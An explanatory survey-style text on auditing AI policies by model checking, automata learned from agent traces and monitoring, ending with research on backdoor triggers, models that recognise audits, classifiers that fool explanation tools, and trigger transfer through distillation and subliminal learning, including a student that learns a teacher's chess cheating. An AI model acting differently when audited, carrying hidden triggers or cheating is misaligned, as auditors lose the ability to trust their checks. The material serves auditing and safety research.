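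This does not mean the copy takes the same action 97% of the time. Two policies that push left with probabilities of 50% and 65% have a divergence below 0.05. The divergence is also below 0.05 between a policy that takes some action 3% of the time and a copy that never takes it, and that rare action could be the fault an auditor is looking for.

The copies also did not learn behaviour that never appears in normal play. Chen, Guo and colleagues trained some policies to take particular actions in five artificial states that do not occur in cart-pole. The copies earned the same reward as these policies in normal play but behaved quite differently in the artificial states.

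## Exhaustive querying: model checking a policy state by state

Decision trees and finite-state controllers generalise from the states an auditor has queried, so they can be wrong about other states. If the policy has no memory and the environment has a finite model, the auditor can avoid this problem by querying the policy in every reachable state and recording its outputs in a table. The table, which serves as the surrogate, agrees with the policy on all of these states by construction, so premise 2 of the audit holds without a statistical argument.

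### A slippery grid

An agent starts in cell 1 of this grid and has to reach the goal in cell 3 without falling into the hole in cell 5.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 2 | 3 (goal) |
| 4 | 5 (hole) | 6 |

With probability 0.8 the agent moves in the direction it chooses, and with probability 0.2 it slides one cell down. If the edge of the grid blocks a move, the agent stays where it is. A run ends at the goal or in the hole.

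The auditor queries the policy in cell 1, and it returns "right". Moving right can lead to cell 2 or cell 4, so the auditor queries those next. The policy outputs "right" in cell 2 and "up" in cell 4. These moves lead only to the goal, the hole or cells the auditor has already queried, so three queries are enough. The agent can never reach cell 6, so its action there doesn't matter.

Once the policy's choices are known, only chance determines what happens next. The grid and the policy together form a Markov chain, which researchers call the *induced Markov chain* of the policy. Let x₁, x₂ and x₄ be the probabilities of eventually falling into the hole from cells 1, 2 and 4:

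x₁ = 0.8x₂ + 0.2x₄
x₂ = 0.2
x₄ = 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₄

The third equation gives x₄ = x₁. Substituting this into the first gives x₁ = 0.16 + 0.2x₁, so x₁ = 0.2, and the agent falls into the hole in 20% of runs.

If the policy returned "right" in cell 4, the agent would eventually walk into the hole from there, so x₄ = 1 and x₁ = 0.36. Changing the action in that one cell nearly doubles the risk, even though the first move leads there in only a fifth of runs.

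### COOL-MC and the logic PCTL

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool for model checking trained neural policies. The user supplies a policy, a property to check and a Markov decision process that describes the environment. COOL-MC builds a Markov chain by querying the network in the initial state, adding the states that the chosen action can lead to, with their probabilities, and repeating this for each new state. It then passes the chain to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, which checks the property by solving the resulting equations numerically.

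The user writes the property in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL). The formula P≤p(φ) means that a run satisfies φ with probability at most p, and P≥p(φ) means at least p. In φ, ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". The slippery grid satisfies P≤0.25(◇ hole) because the agent falls with probability 0.2. The formula P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) requires the agent to reach the goal without colliding first in at least 99% of runs.

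COOL-MC queries the network without inspecting its internals, so the network's size affects only how long each query takes. In a later paper also titled *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons that divides a maintenance budget among three bridges. The full model has 156,579 states, but the chain for this policy has only 27,856. The check took 51 seconds and found a 3.55% probability that a bridge fails within 20 years. The best possible policy would reduce this to zero.

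Checking the induced chain can give a very different result from averaging accuracy over states. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* applies the same check to networks whose weights a language model wrote. All 18 networks written for three tasks achieved the highest possible probability of success. In one task, a taxi has to complete two jobs without running out of fuel. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states, yet completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result. A stricter version of the task also requires the taxi to keep at least four units of fuel whenever it carries a passenger before finishing both jobs. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met this requirement with probability 0.

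### Language models as policies

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extended COOL-MC to policies in which a language model chooses the actions. An encoder I turns each state s into a prompt, the language model f answers it, and a parser O extracts an action from the answer, so the policy is π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

One task is Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes. The agent moves in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The prompt contains the rules, a list of the holes, the current position and an instruction to answer with a single word, such as "left". In the other two tasks, a taxi has to reach a petrol station before its fuel runs out, and a trader has to avoid bankruptcy. The table gives the computed probability of failure for five language models and for networks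 trained by reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result in five hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n e4b | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's agent never falls into the water on the lake, but it never reaches the goal either. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, which fits only a policy that answers "up" in every cell of the top row. The agent then slides back and forth along the upper edge forever, while the goal is in the opposite corner. The trained network falls in with probability 0.18, about the lowest risk possible for an agent that reaches the goal whenever it doesn't fall. An auditor should therefore check both that the agent stays safe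 and that it completes its task.

The proof covers the encoder and parser as well as the language model. The taxi controlled by DeepSeek never ran out of fuel, but two of the model's answers were invalid. When the parser cannot find a valid action, it can substitute a default one, so the safe result may be partly due to the parser.

All five models are small enough to run on a personal computer, so their failures are weak evidence about current frontier models. The experiment does show that the method works on a language model without access to its weights, although it can be slow. Checking DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours on the 16-cell lake.

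### Guarantees from fewer queries

The auditor may not need to query every state, which helps when queries are slow. In the slippery grid, suppose the auditor has queried cells 1 and 2 but not cell 4. The worst answer in cell 4 is "right", which gives a total risk of 0.36. The safest is "down", which keeps the agent in cell 4 forever and gives 0.16. If the auditor accepts a risk of up to 0.4, the policy passes whatever it does in cell 4, but if the limit is 0.3, the auditor has to query that cell.

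*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into an algorithm called *importance-driven testing*. For every state, the algorithm computes the highest and lowest probability of staying safe, over all the ways the policy might act in states not yet queried. A state is safe if the lowest probability meets the required threshold, and unsafe if the highest falls short. The algorithm then ranks the states by how much the choice of action in each could change the highest probability of staying safe. It queries the policy in the top-ranked states, deletes the actions the policy did not choose there, and recomputes both probabilities.

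The algorithm was tested on a grid with lava and slippery tiles, which has 196 states because the agent can face four ways in each of 49 cells. After 33 queries, it had classified every state, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Querying states in random order took nearly 196 queries. The policy had always started from the same place during training. A second policy, trained from random starting places, was safe in every state where safety was possible.

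Importance-driven testing reduces queries but not memory use, because computing its bounds requires a model of the whole environment, not just the part the policy reaches. It therefore seems best suited to slow policies, such as the language models above, in small environments.

For an Atari skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues also grouped similar states into clusters and tested only a fifth of each cluster. If every tested state was safe, they marked the whole cluster as safe. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five but, as they acknowledge, gave up the guarantee. If a cluster of 25 states contains one unsafe state that only a test starting there would reveal, testing five of the states misses it 80% of the time.

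### Errors in the environment model

Exhaustive querying removes the doubt about whether the surrogate matches the policy, but the result still depends on the environment model. COOL-MC lets the user train a policy in one environment and check it against a separately written model, but it does not verify that the two match. The deterioration rates in the bridge study were invented, so Gross warns against relying on the study's absolute figures. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses a model derived from about 17,000 patient records, but the model's probabilities are estimates.

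Small errors in such estimates can change the result considerably. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a children's board game in which players roll a die and try to collect all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.63. If the probability of each face can be anywhere from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of exactly 6/36, the best winning probability ranges from 0.43 to 0.80. Storm can compute such ranges, so an auditor who knows the margin of error for each probability can check the worst case.

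Model checking can miss failures if the model leaves out some states. In *Weight-Space Programming*, the model ended each run after two jobs, and all six taxi networks completed both with probability 1. When the run continued to a third job, two of the six completed it with probability 0. The first check was correct, but it covered no states after the second job.

### Changes to the prompt

For a language model, the proof covers only the prompts the auditor used, and changing one word in a prompt can change the result substantially. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, gave language models the opening "The player won because" and computed the probability that the continuation would lean towards male terms. Replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" led to much higher probabilities than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock".

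An auditor can include several wordings by treating each combination of state and wording as a separate state. Ten wordings then require up to ten times as many queries, and the proof still covers only those ten.

### Policies that choose at random

The basic method assumes that the policy always gives the same answer in the same state. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb fixed the random seeds of their language models to ensure this. That may not be possible with a model that runs on someone else's servers. *Weight-Space Programming* notes that cloud services may return different answers even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely next token.

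If the auditor can read the policy's action probabilities, the method still works. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add every action with a probability above zero to the model and then average over the actions:

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

If the policy in the slippery grid goes up from cell 4 with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, the overall risk is 0.22. An auditor who follows only the most likely action would report 0.20.

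The difference was far larger in a simplified version of the Atari game Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. Counting only the policy's most likely action in each state gave a collision probability of 0, but counting every action it might take gave a probability of 1. The property set no time limit, so even a small chance of a fatal action at each step can make an eventual collision certain. Including every action increased the chain from 8,192 states to 40,960, and the time to build and check it from two and a half minutes to 22.

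With free text, the number of possible answers grows too quickly for a complete check. In their study of prompts, Gross and colleagues treat each partial text as a state. At each step they keep the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.8, or until they have 15 tokens. They put the rest into a single end state that they do not examine. If the selection always reaches 0.8, at least 0.8⁵ = 33% of the probability remains after five tokens, so up to 67% may be unexamined. A computed probability of zero therefore doesn't prove that the model never produces the forbidden text. Even with these limits, the chain for five tokens from Mistral 7B had about 255,000 states.

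### Memory and the number of states

For a policy with memory, one query per state is not enough. Suppose the model for the refund agent records only whether the user has passed the identity check. Two queries would cover both states and miss the payment on the tenth request. The auditor could add the number of refused requests to the state, but would have to know that the agent counts them. If the policy can use its entire history, every history needs its own state, and the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. For language-model agents with long histories, researchers work from recorded runs instead.

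Even when a policy has no memory, there can be too many states to check. Gross, Jansen and colleagues tested a policy that has to avoid two moving obstacles on an n × n grid. The agent and the obstacles can each be in any of the n² cells, so there are n⁶ combinations, and this policy could reach all of them. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, COOL-MC needed 56 minutes for a 10 × 10 grid with a million states and ran out of memory on a 12 × 12 grid with three million. A language model that took one second per answer would need 35 days for the larger grid's queries alone.

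In continuous environments such as cart-pole, the auditor must first round the states to a finite set, and the policy may act differently at the rounded state than at the real one.

### Policies that can recognise the check

Exhaustive querying finds any trigger that is a reachable state of the model, however rarely that state occurs in practice. It cannot find a trigger that the model leaves out, and the model may leave out signs that an audit is under way. The chain contains the policy's answers during the check, so the computed probability does not apply in deployment if the policy answers differently there.

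A fixed network without memory can behave differently only if its input differs. If it receives only a cell number, it gets the same input in the check and in deployment, so it must give the same answer. A language model's prompt contains more clues, such as a date, a description of the task or the names of available tools. If the auditor keeps a clue at one value throughout the check, the proof does not cover its other values.

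An auditor who suspects that a policy relies on a particular input can vary that input and measure the effect. Gross did this with the bridge policy, whose input includes the current year of the 20-year plan. He changed this input so that the policy always received a year from the last four, while the bridges aged as before. The probability of a bridge failure rose from 3.55% to 7.54%. It did not change when he used any of the earlier four-year periods instead. He concludes that the policy had learned to neglect maintenance near the end of the plan, because failures after year 20 did not reduce its reward.

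A single input was enough to double this policy's failure rate, even though the policy was not detecting an audit. An auditor who had tried only early years would have found nothing unusual. The same test works for any clue the auditor can think of, but testing more clues takes more queries.

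## Observation: automata built from the traces of language-model agents

An auditor can query an agent in every state only if the agent has no memory and its environment has a small, known model. L* requires neither condition, but it has to query the agent, which may be impractical. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) gives the example of an agent that operates live user interfaces, since nobody can query such an agent thousands of times to infer a model. If the auditor has traces of what the agent did, *passive learning* can build an automaton from them without any queries.

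### What passive learning lacks

A passive learner can't query the system, so the quality of its model depends on the recorded traces, as the survey *Model Learning* (2019) points out. *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning* (2022) reports that passive learning needed a significantly larger data set than active learning to cover the same behaviour, and that active queries are more likely to reach rare events. But according to *Active vs. Passive* (2022), interaction with the device was the bottleneck in active learning of a Bluetooth protocol.

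Traces also contain no *negative examples*, meaning sequences that the agent would never produce. The recurrent networks in the earlier experiments accepted some strings and rejected others, so the learner saw both kinds. Even a failed run is a positive example, because its trace records something the agent did. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that positive examples alone do not in general identify a language, however many the learner sees. A machine that permits only the recorded traces and a machine that permits every sequence both fit the traces perfectly.

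### Merging the states of three traces

Suppose a coding agent can search files, edit them and run tests, and the auditor has three traces:

1. search, edit, test
2. search, edit, test, edit, test
3. search, search, edit, test

The learner first builds a *prefix tree*, which has one state for each distinct beginning of a trace, including the empty one. Here it has nine states. The tree permits only these three traces and their beginnings, so it would reject a run with three rounds of editing and testing. To generalise, the learner merges states. *Human in the Loop* (2017) dates this family of algorithms to work by Oncina and García in 1992.

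The algorithms differ in which states they merge. *Automata from Agent Traces* uses a very simple rule, which merges all states that the same activity leads to. Four states remain:

| Last activity | Next activity (times observed) |
|---|---|
| None (start) | search (3) |
| search | edit (3), search (1) |
| edit | test (4) |
| test | edit (1) |

The machine now has a loop from edit to test and back, so it permits any number of rounds. This is a guess about the agent, which never did more than two.

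A last step removes every transition that occurs only once in the traces, unless it is the only way out of its state. It keeps the transition from test to edit but removes the one from search to search, so the machine can no longer reproduce the third trace in full. This step is risky in an audit. Suppose that in 2,000 runs the agent deletes a file once, right after an edit. The edit state has other outgoing transitions, so the filter removes the one to "delete". The "delete" state remains, but nothing leads to it, so a model checker would report that the agent never deletes a file.

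Merging by last activity also discards everything that happened earlier. Suppose the refund agent produces the traces "verify, request, pay" and "request, refuse". The merged machine can start with a request and follow it with a payment, so a model checker would report a payment to an unverified user that never took place. Such false alarms are safer than missed violations. Before filtering, the machine permits every recorded trace, so if it satisfies a safety property, every recorded trace does too, though the auditor could have established this by searching the traces.

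A stricter algorithm, Alergia, merges two states only if their continuations occur with similar frequencies, as tested using the Hoeffding bound. With enough traces of each, it can keep a verified user's request separate from an unverified user's.

### What fitness measures

*Automata from Agent Traces* (August 2026) applies the simple rule to twelve public datasets of 184 to 8,337 traces each. The agents write code, browse the web, operate computers and phones, or answer customers. The resulting machines have between 7 and 43 states. These counts are limited evidence about the agents, because the rule always produces one state per activity label plus a starting state. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, the researchers first sorted 175 different commands into seven categories. Finer labels would have produced a larger machine.

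They built each machine from 80% of the traces and replayed the remaining 20% on it. The *replay fitness* of a trace is the share of its steps for which the machine has a transition. Average fitness was at least 0.997 on every dataset. For SWE-agent, other learning methods compare as follows:

| Method | States | Fitness on held-out traces |
|---|---|---|
| Merging by last activity | 25 | 0.999 |
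| Alergia | 35 | 0.999 |
| k-Tails (merges states with the same next two steps) | 333 | 0.971 |
| RPNI (stopped after two minutes) | 59,510 | 0.646 |
| EDSM | 1 | 1.000 |

RPNI and EDSM rely on negative examples to tell good merges from bad ones. Without them, RPNI merged very little and EDSM merged everything into a single state. That state has a loop for every activity, so the machine accepts any sequence. It still gets a perfect fitness score, because fitness penalises a machine only for rejecting something the agent did, not for accepting things the agent would never do.

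The researchers therefore also replayed false traces. On the eight main datasets, their machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real traces with the steps shuffled. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the researchers deleted one step from traces of a telecom support agent, the machine rejected only 61% of the altered traces. This matters for an audit because auditors look for faults such as skipped checks.

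The machines accept many altered traces because they check only adjacent pairs of activities. Most held-out traces had an overall order that never occurred in the training data, yet the machines could still replay them. For predicting the next step, each machine is practically equivalent to a table of how often each activity follows another.

A pair is not always enough context. For SWE-agent, the uncertainty about the next activity is 2.16 bits with no context, 1.06 bits given the previous activity and 0.80 bits given the previous two. A third adds almost nothing. An auditor can test for this before relying on a model with one-step memory. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, fit Markov chains to agent traces and compare a chain that looks one step back with one that looks two steps back. They keep the simpler chain only if

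−2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁) > 0,

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the two chains and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of parameters. The longer memory must improve the fit by more than its extra parameters cost. They also check whether the chain predicts when runs succeed. On held-out traces from seven simulated agent systems, its success probabilities were off by at most 0.053, but they have not yet validated the method on real coding or customer-service traces.

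### The software around the model

Three of the datasets come from a benchmark in which four language models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, handle the same simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. One machine built from all four models' traces replays each model's held-out traces with a fitness of 1.000. This is weak evidence that the models behave alike, since each of them contributed to the machine. A better test is to build the machine from one model's traces and replay another model's traces on it. Average fitness in this test was 0.962 for the airline, 0.972 for the shop and 0.990 for the telecom company. When the machine and the traces came from different datasets, it was at most 0.51.

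*Automata from Agent Traces* concludes that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the automaton more than the language model does. The numbers support this, but some of the similarity between automata from different models comes from the software the agents run in. When an agent looks up an order, the next entry in the trace is always the result of the lookup, whichever model is used. The automaton includes many such regularities along with the policy's choices.

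A machine that fits four policies almost equally well contains little that is specific to any one of them, which is a drawback for auditing a single policy. The models differ more in how often they take each transition. A failure predictor trained on one model's runs had an average score of 0.877 on that model and 0.786 on the others.

### Predicting failure

That score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and fitness alone does no better, because failed runs consist of the same familiar pairs as successful ones.

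The predictor therefore uses what happened in each state, such as the number of visits, the length of messages and the rate of errors, along with how surprising each step was. On held-out runs it reached 0.94 for the telecom agent, 0.80 for SWE-agent and 0.77 for an agent that operates a desktop computer. On a dataset with safe and unsafe runs, it reached 0.89.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the machine. In a direct comparison on SWE-agent, a simple classifier scored 0.813 with features from the machine and 0.793 with features of the activity sequence alone. The first set also included message lengths and errors, so the machine itself may account for less than the 0.02 difference.

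The researchers also simulated a monitor that stops SWE-agent when it seems to be looping. It caught 95.5% of failing runs, on average about a third of the way through, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so a monitor that stopped every run would be right almost as often and would catch every failure. A stricter setting raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. The rule also doesn't carry over to every agent. Failed SWE-agent runs contain about twice as many loops as successful ones, while on the web-browsing dataset WebArena the successful runs loop more.

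*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* takes a different approach to monitoring that needs only 2 to 10 traces. It looks for states that every successful run must pass through and treats the rest as optional. In the three coding traces, search, edit and test would all count as essential. With so few traces, the method can classify an optional step as essential. For example, if a fifth of successful runs skip the tests, three successful runs chosen at random will all include them about half the time.

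### Letting a language model choose the labels

All these methods need someone to decide which events count as the same activity. In Wang, Poskitt and colleagues' *ProbGuard* (2025), a person defines the states through conditions on the system, such as whether a stove is on, and marks some states as unsafe. The method then estimates a Markov chain from traces. The auditor can state a safety property directly in terms of these states, but has to write new conditions for each domain.

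Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, have a language model do this work. They studied an agent that tests the security of computers, with 20 runs on each of 12 test machines and at most 20 turns per run. The labelling has three stages:

1. The language model reads the steps from all the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for what the agent observed in response.
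2. It merges categories that mean the same thing.
3. It goes through each run again and assigns every step a pair of categories, one for the action and one for the observation.

Alergia then turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain for each computer. Two of these chains had 57 and 41 states, too many to read easily, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced each to seven states. For the first, they kept only the shortest paths to success. For the second, they kept the most likely transitions, removed states that could no longer lead to success, and merged groups of states that the agent could cycle through. They warn that this merging can hide important steps, and one step that mattered for success ended up inside a merged group.

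The chains show patterns that are hard to see in single runs. On one computer, after finding a weakness it could use, the agent used it immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring, though the chain does not show why. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the chains to guide smaller language models one step at a time. One small model succeeded in 1 of 60 runs without this guidance and in 23 of 60 with it. The chains therefore contain information about how to do the task, but this doesn't show that they describe the original agent accurately. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan to check formal properties of the chains and use them as monitors, but have not yet done either.

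The chains are built from little data. Twenty runs of at most 20 turns give no more than 400 steps, or about seven per state for the larger chain, so many of its probabilities are rough. If an action never occurs in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14% of runs, at 95% confidence. The same language model controlled the agent and labelled its actions. An auditor who distrusts the agent would do better to use a different model for the labels, because the chain would not show a harmful action that had been labelled as harmless.

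### Memory design and the class of automaton

A finite automaton may be the wrong kind of model for an agent that can store unlimited information. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes a language-model agent's memory as its context and any external stores. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* that the design of this memory determines which class of automaton can describe the agent's possible traces.

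| What the agent can store between steps | Matching automaton | Can an algorithm decide whether an unsafe state is reachable? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | Finite automaton | Yes |
| An unlimited stack, with access only to the top item | Pushdown automaton | Yes |
| An unlimited store that it can read and write anywhere | Turing machine | Not in general |

Their example is an agent that books flights. In the first design, it fills in a fixed form with a destination, a date and a budget. In the second, it can interrupt the booking to check a calendar, interrupt that for another task, and return to the unfinished tasks in reverse order. In the third, it keeps notes that it can extend and reread without limit. Several agents of the first kind become as powerful as the third if they share notes of this kind. Vardhan explains in *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* that interaction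 with an environment does not have this effect by itself, because a Turing machine gets its power from its unlimited tape.

The proofs are about what the surrounding software allows, assuming that the policy gives every allowed action a nonzero probability. If the software blocks payments until a user has passed the identity check, no policy can pay an unverified user, whatever its weights, so the auditor doesn't need a surrogate for that property. But when the software allows both "pay" and "refuse", the auditor can't tell from the classification which one the policy will choose.

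A language model's context window complicates the first row. Even if the refund agent's software has only two states, verified and unverified, a policy that sees the whole conversation in every prompt can still count requests and pay the tenth. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their results hold only if the policy receives no relevant information outside the intended memory.

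Counting the context window as part of the memory makes the agent finite again, but with far too many states to learn. A window of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470,000 possible contents. The window may also not hold a complete record of recent events. According to *From Craft to Constitution* (2025), agents can permanently drop information that seems irrelevant, sometimes losing critical data. Two runs with identical recent steps can therefore continue differently because they dropped different information.

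External memory raises a more practical problem. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes memory within a task from memory that lasts across tasks. If an agent keeps notes from one task to the next, its runs are no longer independent samples of one fixed behaviour, so traces from January may not describe the agent in June, even if nobody has changed the model.

SWE-agent can write and reread files, yet an automaton with 25 states replays its traces almost perfectly. This is consistent with the theory, because the automaton fits the traces by also permitting much that the agent doesn't do. An exact description would have to account for the files' contents.

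### Filling the gaps with queries

Automata built from traces are useful for summarising many runs, spotting unusual ones and estimating which will fail. They can't support claims about situations that the traces don't contain. *Automata from Agent Traces* gives a formula for how many traces are enough to observe every transition at least once. If there are r transitions and each appears in at least a fraction p of runs, then (1/p) ln(r/d) independent runs are enough with probability 1 − d. For 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the formula gives 693 runs. If the rarest transition appears in one run in 10,000, the number rises to about 69,000. The auditor doesn't know p, and the formula doesn't cover anything that ordinary use never triggers.

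Queries could target these gaps. *Human in the Loop* describes a 2008 method by Dupont and colleagues that makes membership queries while merging states. In the coding example, merging implies that the agent may edit again after "search, search, edit, test", which it never did in the traces. The auditor can't order the agent to edit but can control what its tools return, so a natural query is to recreate that situation in a sandbox with a failing test and see what the agent does next. The labels should then distinguish "test passed" from "test failed", as the pairs in *ATLAS* could.

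Such queries are easier to make when the agent is a language model whose only memory is its context, because the auditor can restore any recorded situation by giving the model the transcript up to that point, then change the last tool result and continue. If the agent also uses files or a database, the auditor has to restore those too. If the model samples its answers, the auditor has to repeat each query.

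The automaton can help an auditor choose queries. The one for SWE-agent has 25 states and 24 activities, so there are 600 possible combinations of a state and a next activity, but it has only 51 transitions. The software rules out some of the other 549, and the rest are things the agent has not done or has done only once. An auditor can pick out the dangerous ones and try to provoke them, though each attempt tests only one of the many histories that lead to the same state. A policy that recognises a staged situation may also act differently in it, which is less of a concern with the recorded traces because the agent produced them during ordinary work.

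## Experiments with policies that behave differently when audited

Suppose a surrogate matches the refund agent on every query, but the agent then makes forbidden payments to real users. There are three likely explanations:

- The queries left out a context that matters. For instance, the agent may pay unverified users who write in German, when every test message was in English. Nobody planned this, and an audit with German messages would reveal it.
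- Somebody planted a trigger, such as a phrase that makes the agent pay. The agent would respond to the phrase in an audit too, but the auditor doesn't know what to send.
- The agent, or the company that runs it, recognises the audit and behaves better while it lasts. More queries of the same kind then don't help.

Ordinary policies, such as the bridge policy that neglected maintenance near the end of its plan, provide plenty of evidence for the first explanation. Most evidence on planted triggers comes from experiments in which researchers planted the trigger themselves. These experiments show how such policies behave, but not how common they are.

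Researchers have measured how well language models can tell tests from real use, but there is much less evidence that the models act on the difference. At least one company has reportedly acted on its knowledge of an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, then ran the same searches itself and deleted the adverts it found.

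An auditor can sometimes bound the error caused by missing contexts. If no input is more than c times as common in deployment as in the audit, a surrogate that disagrees with the policy on a fraction e of audit inputs disagrees on at most ce of deployment inputs. With e = 0.1% and c = 20, the bound is 2%. But if every audit input carries some sign of the audit, ordinary deployment inputs never occur in the audit, and the bound gives no information.

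Unnatural queries are one sign that a model is being audited. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a classifier can decide by race or gender on real data and still look unbiased to LIME and SHAP, two common explanation methods that query it with artificial inputs. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this result.

### Does a clone inherit a trigger?

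Cloning a language model is a form of *distillation*, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. Developers use distillation to make smaller models. Two studies from October and November 2026 tested whether a trigger planted in the teacher also appeared in the student.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models to refuse any request that contained a trigger. These teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. Student models of the same size or smaller then learned from the teachers' responses to 3,000 prompts, either ordinary questions or requests for number sequences. The students' training data contained no examples of the triggered behaviour.

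Students that learned from the teacher's sampled text, as in ordinary behavioural cloning, refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, compared with 2.2% before distillation, so the trigger had not transferred. Students that learned to match the teacher's token probabilities refused 20.5% on average. The highest figure, 85.5%, came from a student as large as its teacher, with a trigger made of words common in the training data. Most settings had only one training run, so the individual figures are rough, but the difference between the two methods is large.

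The students also tended to paraphrase the refusal. Mansurov and colleagues searched for the teacher's exact sentence and found it in none of the students' responses, even in the setting with 85.5%. An auditor who defines a forbidden behaviour by its exact wording could likewise miss paraphrases of it.

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) varied whether the training prompts contained the trigger, a rare two-letter string that makes the teacher refuse. They measured *selectivity*, the refusal rate with the trigger minus the average rate with six other two-letter strings. When none of the 3,000 training prompts contained the trigger, the students' selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in all three model families.

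The next table gives selectivity when 150 of the prompts contained the trigger. The last column is for students trained on human-written answers instead of a teacher's, with the planted refusal on the same 150 prompts.

| Model family | Trigger position | Teacher | Student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | End of request | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama | End of request | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
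| Gemma | End of request | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | Random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama | Random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

Llama and Gemma students learned the trigger at the end of a request almost as well without a teacher, so a student's response to a trigger doesn't have to come from the teacher. Even when teacher and student both respond, they may respond to different inputs. The Qwen teachers trained with the trigger at the end refused 99% of requests that ended in any of the other strings, while their students refused 44%. The three Gemma teachers trained the same way also responded to the trigger inside a request, in 44%, 84% and 89% of cases, while their students did so in only 10% to 14%. An auditor who put the trigger inside requests and tested only a student would greatly underestimate how often the teacher responds to it there.

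In the experiments of Mansurov and colleagues, a clone trained on sampled text behaved much the same whether or not the original policy had a trigger. A clean clone is therefore weak evidence that the original is clean. If the recordings contain the trigger, they also contain the policy's response to it, and the auditor can search them directly.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A clone can sometimes learn more than its training data seem to contain. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called *subliminal learning*. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, in which a teacher model instructed to love owls generated number sequences. A student trained on these sequences also came to prefer owls, but only if both models came from the same base model. The preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

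Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a trigger can pass from teacher to student in the same way. They trained teachers to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students from the same base model then learned from about 90,000 number sequences generated by a teacher, which contained neither names nor French. The three students answered in French to an average of 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%, while the teachers did so for 95.5%. Neither the students nor the teachers answered any other prompts in French.

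These students learned from token probabilities and had far more data than the students in Mansurov and colleagues' study. With sampled text alone, the transfer took 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. The trigger was also a broad category instead of a rare string, which may have made it easier to transfer. The two studies are compatible, since a small set of sampled answers is unlikely to pass on a trigger, but a large set or access to probabilities can.

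Behaviour that doesn't depend on a trigger seems to transfer more easily. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used a teacher that cheated in nearly every chess game against a computer. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model. These students also learned from token probabilities. But Mansurov and colleagues found that a teacher's knowledge of a science test can pass to a student through sampled number sequences. A small Qwen student scored 56.3% when its teacher had trained on the test's practice questions and 47.4% when the teacher had not.

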